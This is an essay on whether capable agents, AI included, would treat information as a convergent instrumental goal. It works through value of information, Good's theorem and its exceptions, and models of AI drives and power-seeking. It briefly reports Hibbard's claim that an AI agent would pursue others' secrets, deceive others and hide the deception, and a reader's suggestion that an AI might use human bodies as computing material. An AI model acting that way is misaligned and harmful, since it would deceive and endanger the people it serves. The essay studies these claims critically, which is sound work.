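# Whether information is the resource a more capable intelligence would most want, and how it should be shared

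## The claim and the terms it uses

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same means. In this literature, an agent is anything that has goals, forms beliefs about the world and acts in the way it believes will best serve those goals. People are agents, companies arguably are, and developers now build AI systems that behave like agents. Survival is the usual example of a shared means, because an agent that no longer exists can do little for any goal. Writers on the subject commonly add physical resources and information. A bolder claim is that as agents grow more capable, information or the capacity to process it becomes their scarcest input, and that how they treat one another and human beings then depends on who gets it.

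"Information" can stand for several things in that claim. Imagine three towns on three rivers, each with a floodgate and a computer that must decide before dawn whether to open it. The first town's computer has every rainfall and river-gauge reading from the past century, including tonight's, but it needs nine days to turn them into a forecast. The second town's computer could finish a forecast in a minute, but the storm has cut the cable to the gauges, so it has no readings. The third town's computer has both the readings and the speed, and it has a correct forecast by midnight, but its gate, the only thing it controls, rusted shut years ago. If all three towns flood, a newspaper might well blame poor information each time, even though the first town needed a faster computer, the second a new cable, and the third a crew with a cutting torch to free the gate.

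### Bits

In this report, information means whatever reduces an agent's uncertainty about something. The standard measure comes from telephone engineering. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) treats a message as one selection from a set of possible messages. If all of them are equally likely, the logarithm of their number measures the information produced by choosing one. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the binary digit, or bit, a word Shannon credited to J. W. Tukey.

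A fair coin has two equally likely results, so learning how it fell yields log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A fair die has six, so learning which face came up yields log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. Learning only that the number is even halves the possibilities from six to three, which yields one bit and leaves log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, to be learned. The two amounts add up to the original 2.58. This is a large part of why Shannon chose the logarithm, since he wrote that two punched cards ought to hold twice as much information as one.

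When the possibilities are not equally likely, the measure is the average of log₂(1/p) over all results, with each weighted by its probability p. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten yields only about 0.47 bits per toss, because the result is rarely surprising.

Shannon deliberately left meaning out of his measure of information, calling it "irrelevant to the engineering problem". A bit about a river and a bit about a coin in somebody's pocket are the same size. The measure doesn't show which of them an agent should care about, because that depends on what the agent wants.

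### Goals and expected utility

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something the agent wants because it helps achieve another goal, and a convergent instrumental goal is one that serves a very wide range of final goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goals might be. For example, an artificial mind might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or about calculating decimals of pi. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and this report uses the word in the same sense.

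Expected utility is the average of how good the possible results are for an agent, weighted by their probabilities. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a clear version of the usual model, in which an agent moves through a decision tree. The agent chooses at some branching points, and chance decides at others with fixed probabilities. The agent's utility function assigns a number to the outcome at the end of each path, and the agent follows the strategy with the highest expected utility. Tarsney concedes that maximizing expected utility is a substantive assumption, but it concerns how the agent chooses its means and leaves its final goals open, since a utility function can rank the outcomes in any order.

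The flood fits this model. Say the river has a 30% chance of topping the wall. Opening the gate ruins crops worth 2 million either way. Keeping it shut costs nothing if the river stays below the top of the wall and 10 million if it doesn't. A computer with no forecast compares a certain loss of 2 million with an average loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3 million, and opens the gate. With a perfect forecast, it would open the gate only when the river was going to top the wall, and the average loss would fall to 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 million.

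The forecast is therefore worth 1.4 million. This is its value of information, meaning how much the agent's expected result improves if it can learn something before it chooses. The statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain idealised conditions, the value of free information is never negative. The forecast settles a 30–70 question, so it carries only about 0.88 bits. The result of a coin toss carries more, but it would be worth nothing to the town. The forecast is also worth nothing in the case of the rusted gate. Bostrom notes that information has zero value for an agent if it will never affect any of that agent's decisions, at least if the agent does not also value knowledge for its own sake.

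### Access and processing capacity

Information access means the observations and records an agent can obtain. Processing capacity means how much the agent can compute, store and transmit, which for AI systems is commonly called compute.

Shannon's teletype example shows the difference between a channel's capacity and the information it actually carries. A teletype with 32 symbols can carry five bits per symbol, so a machine that sends ten symbols a second has a capacity of 50 bits a second. Whether the line reaches that maximum depends on the source feeding it, and the capacity is still 50 bits a second when nothing is being sent.

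Bostrom's two odd agents further show how the terms differ. The one that calculates pi needs no observations, because the digits follow from the definition of pi and the agent only has to compute them. The sand-counter would still have to look at the beach even if it owned every processor on Earth. However, calculation does reduce the pi agent's uncertainty, so its results count as information in the sense above even though it has observed nothing. This makes it easy to move from "agents want information" to "agents want computers" without noticing that the claim has changed.

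The literature on convergence mostly treats information and computing power separately. Bostrom mentions information when discussing cognitive enhancement and covers computing power later, under resource acquisition. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) lists computing power, the ability to observe the environment, and energy as separate things that would make an agent more effective.

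Which resource an agent should want more of depends on its binding constraint, the only limit whose loosening would improve the result. For the town with the slow computer, a machine fast enough to finish by dawn would save 1.4 million on average, while another century of readings would save nothing. Where the storm cut the cable, having the readings would save 1.4 million, while a second processor would save nothing. Where the gate is rusted, neither more readings nor more computing power would help. Freeing the gate would save 2.4 million, reducing the average loss from 3 million to 0.6 million, because the computer already has its forecast.

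The definition is strict, and real cases often don't fit it. A town with a slow computer and a broken cable gains nothing from fixing only one. In other cases, a little more of any input may help a little, and it is then more useful to compare how much each input helps for the same outlay.

The last two terms come from economics. A good is rival if one party's use leaves less for others, and excludable if someone can keep others from using it. The flood forecast is non-rival because the town can send a copy downstream and still have its own. It is also excludable, since the town can put it behind a password. An hour on a processor is excludable too, but it is rival, because an hour spent on the flood model cannot also be spent on the payroll. Access is partly rival as well. While a satellite camera is aimed at one valley, it is not photographing the next, so an agent that needs a fresh observation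 may have to wait, though the photograph can be copied for almost nothing once it exists.

### The argument in five premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Almost any final goal gives an agent a reason to acquire information.
2. That reason is strong enough to make the agent acquire as much information as it can.
3. As intelligence grows, information or processing capacity becomes the binding constraint.
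4. What is scarce decides whether agents cooperate or compete.
5. The division of what is scarce is therefore a moral question.

No single writer seems to have set out all five steps of the argument. Premise 1 has the longest history. Bostrom expected agents to "instrumentally value many kinds of information", and Hibbard calls access to information "fundamental to an AI agent". One of the closest statements of premise 3 comes from *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025), a framework for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to want what people want them to want. The framework describes knowledge as "the foundational resource needed to acquire additional resources". That puts knowledge first in order, but the resource needed first is not necessarily the scarcest.

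Dekan's blog post *AI Needs Us?* is probably the text closest to the whole argument. He supposes that a superintelligent AI would want to learn as much as possible, and infers that it would keep humanity alive as something to learn from. This gives him a version of premise 2 and a conclusion about how such an AI would treat people, but his reasoning doesn't involve scarcity or fair division.

Premises 1 and 2 look alike but need different support. Bostrom's statement of convergence infers the second from the first in a single sentence, saying that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates the two claims. He observes that money would help with many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also cares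 about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He is writing about power, but an agent could also find information useful and not pursue it. A doctor might treat patients better after reading the medical file of everyone in town, but still choose not to read the neighbours' files. Thorstad also treats how far an agent would pursue something as a separate claim that needs its own argument. Premise 2 contains such a claim in the words "as much as it can".

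Premise 3 is a comparison between inputs, so it could be false even if an agent badly wanted information, provided the agent was shorter of something else. The premise has two readings. The access reading is that an agent that reasons better learns more from each record, so it sooner exhausts what its records can teach, and then only new observations help. The processing reading is that records pile up faster than the agent can work through them, much as the economist Herbert Simon held that an abundance of information makes attention scarce. Under the strict definition of a binding constraint, the two readings cannot both be true of one agent at the same time, because each implies that more of the other input would not help. Both may be wrong. Hibbard, for example, expects energy and other physical resources to become the limit.

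If "intelligence" meant processing capacity, the processing reading would be close to self-contradictory, because the agents with the most capacity would be the ones held back by a lack of it. Bostrom's definition avoids this problem because skill at planning is different from the hardware the planner runs on. A more skilful planner may find uses for more hardware than a less skilful one could.

The choice of reading also affects premise 4. If agents lack access to information, one agent can give another what it needs and keep its own copy. This leaves plenty of room for exchange but doesn't guarantee it, because some information loses value as it spreads. A trader who knows tomorrow's price, for example, profits only while others don't know it. Self-Aware Systems' *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a text from the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro's site, describes systems acquiring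 information both with and without exchange, "through trading, spying, breaking in, or through better sensors". If agents lack processing capacity, a processor-hour used by one is unavailable to the others. They can still rent, trade or take turns, as people do with land and fuel, but every allocation leaves some agent with less than it could have used.

People have a different role in each version of the claim. Dekan's superintelligence has a reason to keep people around because they give it access to observations it cannot get elsewhere. One reader replied that an AI could also learn more by computing further digits of pi, and that it could use the atoms in human bodies to do so. In the reader's version, the AI still wants to learn, but its scarce input is processing capacity, and people are raw material for it.

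Premise 5 requires a view about whose interests count and what a fair share is, which the other four premises do not supply. Here too the two inputs raise different problems. Letting one more person read a record takes it from nobody, so anyone who wants to refuse access has to justify it, usually on grounds of privacy, safety or the cost of producing the record. Processing capacity is limited, so even a well-meaning owner has to turn some claimants down, and the dispute is over how large each share should be.

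## What information is worth to an agent that has to decide

A landowner has a dry field that may have water under it. She can drill, which will earn her 100 if there is water and nothing if there isn't, or she can lease the field to a neighbour for 60. She thinks water and no water are equally likely. Drilling is therefore worth 50 on average, so if she learns nothing more, she will lease the field.

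Suppose she can first have a free survey that is right 80% of the time, whether or not there is water. If it indicates water, her probability of water rises to 80%, drilling is worth 80, and she drills. If it indicates dry ground, the probability falls to 20%, drilling is worth only 20, and she leases for 60. The two results are equally likely, so before she sees the survey she expects (80 + 60) / 2 = 70. The survey is worth 10 to her, because without it she would lease for 60.

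The same calculation works for any decision. Let P(s) be the probability the agent gives to a state of the world s, U(a, s) the utility of act a in that state, and e a possible result of an observation. Then:

Expected utility without the observation = maxₐ Σₛ P(s) U(a, s)

Expected utility with the observation = Σₑ P(e) maxₐ Σₛ P(s | e) U(a, s)

Σ means "add up" and max means "take the highest". In the first line, the agent averages each act's payoff over the states and picks the best act. In the second, it waits for the result, picks the best act given that result, and then averages over the results. The value of information is the second line minus the first, which for the landowner is 70 − 60 = 10.

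P(s | e) is the agent's probability for s once it has learned e. Under the standard rule, conditionalization, the agent rules out every possibility in which e is false and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. Among 100 fields like the landowner's, 50 would have water, and the survey would find it in 40 of them. The other 50 would be dry, and the survey would wrongly indicate water in 10 of them. After a positive survey, hers could be any of 50 fields, 40 of which have water, so her probability of water is 80%.

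### Good's theorem

Good's theorem states that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that updates by this rule and then chooses the best act, and the landowner's numbers show why.

| | Survey points to water | Survey points to dry ground | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drill | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| Lease | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Better of the two | 80 | 60 | 70 |

Without the survey, she has to choose one row and accept its average, so the most she can expect is 60. With the survey, she can take the higher number in each column, and those numbers average 70. The theorem, as Bradley and Steele (2016) put it in *Can free evidence be bad?*, is that the average of the maximums is always at least as high as the maximum average.

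The general proof starts with the act the agent would choose without looking, called the favourite. After any result, the agent can still choose the favourite, and it will switch only if another act now has a higher expected utility. So given any result, the act it chooses has an expected utility at least as high as the favourite's.

This inequality holds for every result, so it still holds when we weight both sides by the probability of each result and sum over all the results. The informed agent therefore expects at least as much as it would by sticking to the favourite whatever the result.

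Finally, if the agent sticks to its favourite whatever the result, its expected utility is the same as before it looked. Conditionalization guarantees this, because the possible new probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, average out to the old one. The landowner may end up at 80% or 20%, but the average is still 50%. So the informed agent expects at least as much utility as the uninformed one. They expect the same amount only if the favourite would still be at least tied for best after every result the agent thinks possible.

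Good published the proof in 1967, in a three-page note answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct relative to its own evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, shows that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had given substantially the same answer in 1931, for a series of bets. Frank Ramsey had proved a version in a two-page manuscript first published in 1990, and L. J. Savage included a proof in *The Foundations of Statistics* in 1954. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, thinks the real contribution was the proof's definition of the value of evidence in terms of the choice it leads the agent to make.

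The theorem is about what an agent should expect on average, and true evidence can still mislead in a particular case. In 10 of the 100 fields, the survey wrongly indicates water, and the landowner drills and gets nothing when leasing would have earned her 60. In another 40, it correctly indicates water, and she drills and gets 100 instead of 60. In the remaining 50, she leases, as she would have done without the survey. Over the 100 fields she gains 1,600 and loses 600, a net gain of 10 per field.

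### The ceiling

The landowner could also ask for more surveys. Suppose each one is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent.

| Free surveys | Expected payoff | Gain from the latest survey |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | |
| One | 70 | 10 |
| Two | 71.6 | 1.6 |
| Three | 74.8 | 3.2 |
| Certainty | 80 | |

The third survey is worth twice as much as the second, so each additional survey isn't always worth less than the one before. The second survey changes her decision only if the first pointed to water and the second points to dry ground. The chance of water is then back to 50%, so she leases for 60 instead of drilling for an expected 50. If the first pointed to dry ground and the second points to water, the chance is also 50%, but she was already going to lease. The second survey therefore gains her 10 in 16% of cases, which makes it worth 1.6.

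The third survey matters only when the first two disagree, which happens 32% of the time. She is then as uncertain as she was before the first survey, so another one is worth 10 to her, as the first was. The third survey is therefore worth 3.2 on average.

The gains can never add up to more than 20, however they are spread out. If she knew for certain whether there was water, she would drill in half the cases and lease in the other half, and would expect (100 + 60) / 2 = 80. More information could not improve on that, because she would already be making the better choice in each case. Any information about the field is therefore worth at most 80 − 60 = 20 to her.

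This ceiling depends on the decision she faces. If the neighbour offered 95 for the lease instead of 60, certainty would be worth only 2.5, and the first survey would be worth nothing because she would still lease even at an 80% chance of water. If the neighbour offered 100, certainty would also be worth nothing. Yet learning whether there is water gives her one bit of information at all three prices. At the original price of 60, a survey that was right only 55% of the time would be worth nothing to her, because even a favourable result would not raise the expected value of drilling above 60.

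The most that information can be worth also depends on which acts are available. Pettigrew points out that gathering evidence in effect gives the agent a new act, such as "drill if the survey points to water, otherwise lease". If the agent can already choose that act directly, the evidence adds nothing. For example, a drilling company might offer the landowner 100 if it finds water and 60 if it doesn't. She would then expect 80 without learning anything about the field, and even a perfect survey would be worth nothing to her.

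An agent with many decisions to make has more use for information. If the landowner had a thousand such fields, each with a separate chance of water, perfect surveys of all of them would be worth 20,000. Pettigrew shows that the theorem still holds when an agent doesn't yet know which decisions it will face, provided the agent also learns from the decision it is offered. For example, if an oil company asks to lease the field, the offer may be evidence about what is under the field.

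The formula works for any utility function, which lends some support to the premise that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to acquire information. But an agent would have a reason to acquire as much as it can only if it kept finding decisions that more information could improve by enough to justify the resources needed to get it.

### Costs and stopping

Gathering information usually takes time, money or other resources. Pettigrew subtracts the utility lost in gathering evidence from the utility the evidence is expected to bring, then compares the result with the expected utility of everything else the agent could be doing. An agent should stop inquiring when something else has a higher expected utility.

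This can be harder than it sounds. Suppose each survey costs 2 and the landowner has to order them all in advance. One survey leaves her with 70 − 2 = 68. Two leave her with 67.6, because the second adds 1.6 and costs 2. If she stopped at one because the second doesn't pay for itself, she would miss that three leave her with 68.8. As Pettigrew notes, a series of steps can be worth starting even when some of them make things worse, as with a course of dental treatment.

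She does better still if she can see each result before ordering the next survey. Her best plan at this price is to keep ordering until one answer is two ahead of the other, because another survey would then cost more than it could be expected to add. This plan takes just under three surveys on average. She expects to make about 77.1 from the field and pay about 5.9 for the surveys, leaving her with 71.2. If surveys cost more than 10 each, she shouldn't order any.

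The same reasoning applies to thinking. Say the landowner already has the raw measurements for all the surveys, but her computer needs a day to analyse each one, and every day of delay costs her 2 whichever act she chooses. Her problem is then the same as before, although she is making no new observations. Around 1990, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea into a theory of how programs should decide what to compute. They defined the value of a computation as how much it is expected to improve the agent's choice of act, minus the loss from the time it takes.

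Working out the best course of computation can itself take a lot of computing, so Russell and Wefald proposed shortcuts, such as judging each step as if the agent would act straight after it. If the landowner's first analysis points to dry ground, a second one can't change her decision on its own, so under this shortcut she would stop and lease for 60. But two more results in a row that point to water would bring her probability of water back up to 80%. If she continues with the full plan, she can expect about 61.6 after costs, so the shortcut loses her about 1.6, though on a harder problem it might save far more than that in planning.

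Good's theorem extends to pure thought. Skyrms shows in *The Value of Knowledge* that it holds whether an agent's beliefs change because of an observation, a calculation or a sudden insight, as long as the agent trusts the change in advance. This means that, supposing it will end up 80% sure of something, the agent should already be 80% sure of it. Skyrms also observes that an agent can't learn anything from a calculation if it is already certain of the result.

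However, he warns against applying the theorem repeatedly. If free information were always available and the agent could always postpone its decision, an agent that took every piece would never act. The theorem compares choosing now with learning something and then choosing, and doesn't cover a policy of never choosing. So even an agent with free information has to evaluate its whole plan of inquiry, including when to stop.

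### When looking affects what is at stake

The proof assumes that gathering information doesn't make the agent's options worse. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure that it is. The landowner would have the same problem if the only available survey were a test bore that cracked the rock and let the water drain away. The simplest reply is that such information isn't free, because getting it uses up the match or drains the water. Learning something can also leave an agent worse off if others know that it has learned it, but that requires a second agent.

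Newcomb's problem is more troublesome, because looking doesn't physically change anything. A reliable predictor has set out a clear box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would take both. Under evidential decision theory, agents judge an act partly by what it is evidence for. Taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that it holds the million, so an agent following the theory takes only that box.

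Skyrms then adds a free look into the opaque box before the agent chooses, and supposes that the predictor is just as accurate with people who are offered the look. Once an evidential agent has seen what is inside, it will take both boxes, because doing so is always worth $1,000 more. The predictor will probably have foreseen this and left the box empty. The agent therefore turns down free information about what is in the box.

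Causal decision theory evaluates an act only by what it would bring about. Since the money is already there or it isn't, a causal agent has no reason to refuse to look, and Skyrms proves that Good's theorem holds for such agents. Pettigrew describes a stronger result from Michael Nielsen in 2024, which covers theories that evaluate an act by supposing that the agent performs it. Among these, the theorem holds only for a particular family of causal theories. Anyone who finds Good's theorem obvious can count this against evidential decision theory. A defender can answer that agents who refuse to look and take one box tend to end up richer than agents who look and take both. With a predictor who is right 60% of the time, the first group averages $600,000 and the second $401,000.

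Ahmed and Salow (2017), in *Don't Look Now*, argue that "look before you leap" is bad advice even when looking costs nothing. They advise instead making your act depend on the answer to a question, and looking first only when that helps you do so. The landowner's survey meets this condition because it lets her drill in most cases where there is water and lease in most cases where there isn't.

They also describe a case in which looking misleads an agent every time. A clock has one hand, no markings and 60 possible positions, numbered 0 to 59. Someone who glances at it can place the hand only to within one position. If it points to 53, she learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so if she started with no idea where the hand was, she now thinks it is twice as likely to be on an even number as on an odd one. Whenever the hand is on an even number, she thinks an odd number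 is twice as likely.

She is now offered two bets at 60 cents each. One pays a dollar if the number is odd, the other if it is even. If she doesn't look, each bet is worth 50 cents to her, so she buys neither and loses nothing. If she looks, she becomes two-thirds confident of the wrong answer, buys the wrong bet and loses 60 cents. She can work this out beforehand, so she should refuse to look.

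The natural objection is that she can work it out afterwards too. If she knows that her evidence is "52, 53 or 54", and knows how her eyesight works, she can infer that the hand is at 53, the only position that would have given her this evidence. Ahmed and Salow reply that people can't learn a position that precisely from a glance, so she must have evidence without being able to tell exactly what it is. Whether that is possible is disputed, but they argue that the dispute is enough for their purpose, because a platitude shouldn't depend on a contested theory of perception.

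Another reply accepts the case but changes the rule for updating. Miriam Schoenfield has shown, in a result Pettigrew discusses, that the best plan in such cases is to update on the fact that one received the evidence, rather than on the evidence itself. The viewer could then work out the exact position. But following this plan seems to require her to know which evidence she received, which the case rules out, and philosophers still disagree about whether she could follow it.

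How she spreads her belief also matters. If a glance at 52 made her 80% sure of 52 and only 10% sure of each neighbour, looking would be a good idea. Even if she spreads her belief evenly, looking is a bad idea only for some decisions. Pettigrew points out that in a 12-position version, a glance would still help her bet on which half of the dial the hand was in.

### Risk and imprecise beliefs

Good's theorem also depends on the agent maximizing expected utility, and some philosophers think a rational agent may give extra weight to bad outcomes. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer getting £1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million.

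Suppose 100 lottery tickets decide both choices. Within each choice, tickets 1 to 89 pay the same whichever option the person takes, so only the last 11 matter. If she learns that she holds one of those 11, both choices become a choice between £1 million for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of £5 million. Whichever she then prefers, she will have changed her mind about one of the original choices. Pettigrew concludes that in that choice she would not value learning beforehand which group her ticket was in. If her original preferences are reasonable, so is refusing free information. A defender of expected utility can instead take the refusal as a sign that the preferences were unreasonable.

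An agent may also lack exact probabilities. If nobody has told it anything about how likely an event is, settling on 50% rather than 40% or 60% may seem arbitrary. Philosophers represent such an agent with a set of probability functions instead of one. Bradley and Steele show that Good's theorem doesn't hold for all such agents.

In one example, ten black and ten white marbles are split between two urns, ten marbles in each, but the agent doesn't know how many of each color are in either urn. A fair coin picks an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. The agent can take a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Since half the marbles are black and each urn is equally likely, the chance of black is exactly 50%, and the bet is worth 1 on average.

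The agent can learn for free which urn the coin picked. But that urn might contain only black marbles, only white ones, or any mixture, so learning this changes the agent's probability of black from exactly 50% to anything from 0% to 100%. The bet's expected utility then ranges from −1 to 3. If the agent follows gamma-maximin, a cautious rule that picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest, it will turn down the bet whichever urn it learns about, and end up with nothing. It can foresee this, so it would pay any amount less than 1 to avoid finding out.

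One way to avoid this problem is to require exact probabilities. An agent that knows no more about one urn than about the other could keep its probability at 50% after learning which urn the coin toss selected. It would then still take the bet, and the information would do it no harm. The drawback is that the agent has to assign an exact probability to something it knows almost nothing about.

Bradley and Steele prefer to keep imprecise beliefs and drop gamma-maximin. They favour a more permissive rule that excludes an option only when another is better according to every probability function in the agent's set. They prove that under this rule an agent never has to pay to avoid free evidence, though it is still allowed to, and that no other rule does better in this respect. This is weaker than Good's result, under which such payments are never allowed. Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*,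 proves that agents with coherent imprecise beliefs defer, in a precise sense, to the opinions they would have if they were better informed. Under a cautious enough rule, such an agent can still pay to avoid becoming better informed.

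## Whether agents with almost any goal would seek information

By Good's theorem, an agent that wants oil can't expect to lose from a free survey, and neither can an agent that wants the oil left in the ground. The theorem does not show whether either agent would seek out the survey, or how much it would give up to get it.

### From drives to secrets

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all advanced AI systems would share certain drives. He later defined a drive, on Self-Aware Systems, as a tendency that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts it. In 2008 he stressed a system's need for information about itself. Changes to its own software last, so a good change benefits the system for its whole future, while a bad one can do permanent damage. A system without a good model of itself would therefore have a strong reason to study itself and build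 one.

His usual example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. It would want computing power to run its algorithms and money to buy chess books and hire tutors, so information is one of the things it would want money for. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) listed space, time, free energy and matter as the basic resources that almost any system would want, but not information.

Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people in modern societies have a reason to file a tax return, almost whatever else they want, but we wouldn't usually call that a drive. He expects agents to value information in the same unemotional way. He also gives several reasons why they might not want more of it.

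An agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. Knowledge also takes time and effort to acquire and space to store. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. Some agents may also have a final goal that requires ignorance, as people do when they avoid learning the score of a match they have recorded. Ignorance can also be useful when other agents know about it, as when a courier can't be forced to reveal the combination of a safe because he doesn't know it.

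Bostrom and Omohundro also disagree about how far an agent would go to correct its beliefs. If an agent's beliefs break the rules of probability, a bookmaker can offer it a set of bets that each look good but together guarantee a loss. Omohundro expects a self-improving system to look for and remove every such weakness, unless doing so takes too many resources. Bostrom replies that an agent that never expects to meet such a bookmaker loses little by leaving its beliefs as they are.

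Hibbard infers that an AI agent will try to observe the information it needs even if other agents consider that information secret. The agent learns its model of the world from observations, so better observations give it better predictions and, on average, better results. He also expects it to keep secrets of its own, mislead others, hide the deception, and watch for signs that someone has found out. An agent that can handle more complexity than its rivals might deliberately make their world more complicated, as a financial firm might do by selling products its customers can't understand.

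An agent has a reason to seek a secret whenever the benefit of knowing it outweighs the effort and risk of getting it, but it has a reason to guard its own secrets only if others would use them against it. Two agents that both want a village to escape a flood, for example, have no reason to hide their river readings from each other. Hibbard says agents would both seek and guard secrets when their goals conflict with those of others, though he adds that an agent may sometimes calculate that cooperation serves it better.

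### Three lockers and a random agent

In 1980, Hibbard wrote a program that played the board game Othello. It played much better once he had it subtract the number of moves open to its opponent from the number open to itself, and after that nobody in his university department could beat it. Tarsney generalises the idea of keeping one's choices open and uses it to prove that information is a convergent instrumental goal in at least a limited sense.

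Suppose one locker contains an umbrella, another a trumpet and a third a cake, but the agent doesn't know which is which. It may open one locker and keep what it finds. In Tarsney's model, a strategy is a plan for every choice the agent might face, and each strategy gives each final outcome some probability. He calls such a set of probabilities a lottery. The agent here has only one lottery available, because whichever locker it opens, it has a one in three chance of getting each item.

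Now someone offers the agent a free list of what is in each locker. With the list, it can get the umbrella, the trumpet or the cake for certain, or choose among them at random with any probabilities it likes. It can also ignore the list and open the left-hand locker, with the same one-in-three chance of each item as before. Free information can never shrink the set of available lotteries, because the agent can still do anything it could have done without the information.

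Whether the agent takes the list depends on its goals, and Tarsney supposes that we know nothing about those. He therefore imagines drawing its utility function at random, under three conditions:

- The draw doesn't favour any outcome. If we swap the utilities of the umbrella and the cake, the new function is exactly as likely as the old one.
- The draw doesn't exclude any kind of utility function in advance.
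- There is zero probability of drawing a function that gives every outcome the same utility, because an agent like that would in effect have no goals.

Tarsney calls an agent with such a utility function a random agent. It maximizes expected utility, and when two options are equally good it picks one at random. He defines three strengths of convergence. A goal is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the option that serves it as the option that doesn't. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the option that serves it, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses that option with probability 1.

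At the lockers, the agent takes the list with probability 1. Without the list, it would be equally likely to get each item, so if it prefers any item to another, the list lets it do better.

Suppose, however, that the agent may take a free cake from a table by the door instead of opening a locker. The list still adds to the lotteries the agent can reach, but it doesn't help an agent that likes cake best, which could already be certain of getting one. Leaving ties aside, each item is equally likely to be a random agent's favourite, so there is a one-third chance that the agent likes cake best. In that case, it decides at random whether to take the list. The overall chance that a random agent takes the list is therefore 2/3 + 1/6, or 5/6, which is strict convergence but not absolute convergence.

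If the list gave only the lockers' serial numbers, it wouldn't add any lotteries, and the agent would be as likely to refuse it as to accept it. In general, free information is sure only to leave the agent with at least the lotteries it had, which guarantees just the weak form. A stronger form requires the information to bear on something the agent can do.

In the model, agents will also sometimes accept a risk to get information. Suppose there is no cake by the door, and an agent that tries for the list risks being left with the item it likes least. An agent that cares only about the umbrella would accept a risk of up to two in three. An agent that likes the umbrella and the trumpet almost equally and can't stand cake would accept only about one in three. If the free cake is back on its table, an agent that likes cake best wouldn't accept any risk. So we can know that an agent has a reason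 to want information without knowing how much risk it would accept to get it.

### Choices the model cannot rank

Tarsney's results apply most clearly when one option offers every lottery that another does, plus others. He concedes that real choices are rarely like this because most involve trade-offs. For example, if somebody else might take the umbrella while the agent is reading the list, stopping to read opens some possibilities and closes others.

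A looser measure of power, such as one that counted how many outcomes an agent could influence and by how much, would not solve the problem. Tarsney proves that if we assume only his three conditions about the agent's goals, no ranking that covers every pair of situations can be even weakly convergent.

We can adapt his proof to the lockers. Suppose the agent may name an item and ask one of two clerks for help. Ines will point to a locker that doesn't contain the item. Paul will try to point to the locker that does, but he is right only three times in five.

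An agent that would be happy with either the umbrella or the trumpet but hates cake should ask Ines, who can make sure it avoids the cake. If it asks Paul, it will have at least a one in five chance of getting the cake. An agent that wants only the umbrella should ask Paul, who gives it a three in five chance, while Ines can give it at most a one in two chance. Tarsney calls these two kinds of agent easy to please and hard to please. Unless we know which kind is more common, we can't predict which clerk a random agent will ask. Agents also don't always prefer the clerk who supplies more information. Ines supplies about 0.58 bits about the lockers and Paul about 0.21, but the hard-to-please agent still prefers Paul.

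Tarsney also assumes that agents are certain their goals won't change. Without this assumption, even free information can be unwelcome. Suppose an agent wants the umbrella now but expects to want the trumpet by the time it opens a locker. With the list, its later self would go straight to the trumpet, but without it the agent has a one in three chance of getting the umbrella. Given what it wants now, it should refuse the list.

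This matters because capable agents may not always protect their goals. Bostrom expects them to, but Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality doesn't require it. If they are right, a rational agent could still have reason to withhold information from its future self.

Tarsney thinks his results predict more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost for certain. Such power would tempt nearly any agent that maximizes expected utility. The results may tell us relatively little about a world with many powerful agents, where pursuing power is risky and rules out other things an agent might want, such as a quiet private life. Information alone gives absolute power only in a world as simple as the lockers, where an agent that knows which door to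 open can open it. In other worlds, an agent also needs the means to act on what it knows, which the town with a perfect forecast and a rusted floodgate lacked.

### Objections to the argument from random goals

Tarsney quotes the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow's complaint that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and at no cost, then power is useful by definition, and it is uninteresting to say so. A similar complaint applies to free information, since "free" excludes most of what could make information not worth getting. Tarsney answers that an idealised result can still be a useful approximation, and that his results also show when agents would accept a cost. This seems a fair defence of the claim that almost any agent has some reason to want information. It is less helpful for judging whether that reason would outweigh the agent's other reasons.

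In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also starts from randomly selected desires and finds that instrumental rationality makes agents more likely to choose some options than others, including options that leave less to chance and options that preserve their present desires. Tarsney reports that Gallow doesn't think power-seeking is a convergent goal.

The bias against chance gives some support to the view that agents will seek information, because an informed agent can often leave less to chance. With the list, the agent gets the umbrella every time instead of one time in three. But it could also leave less to chance without learning anything, by taking the cake by the door.

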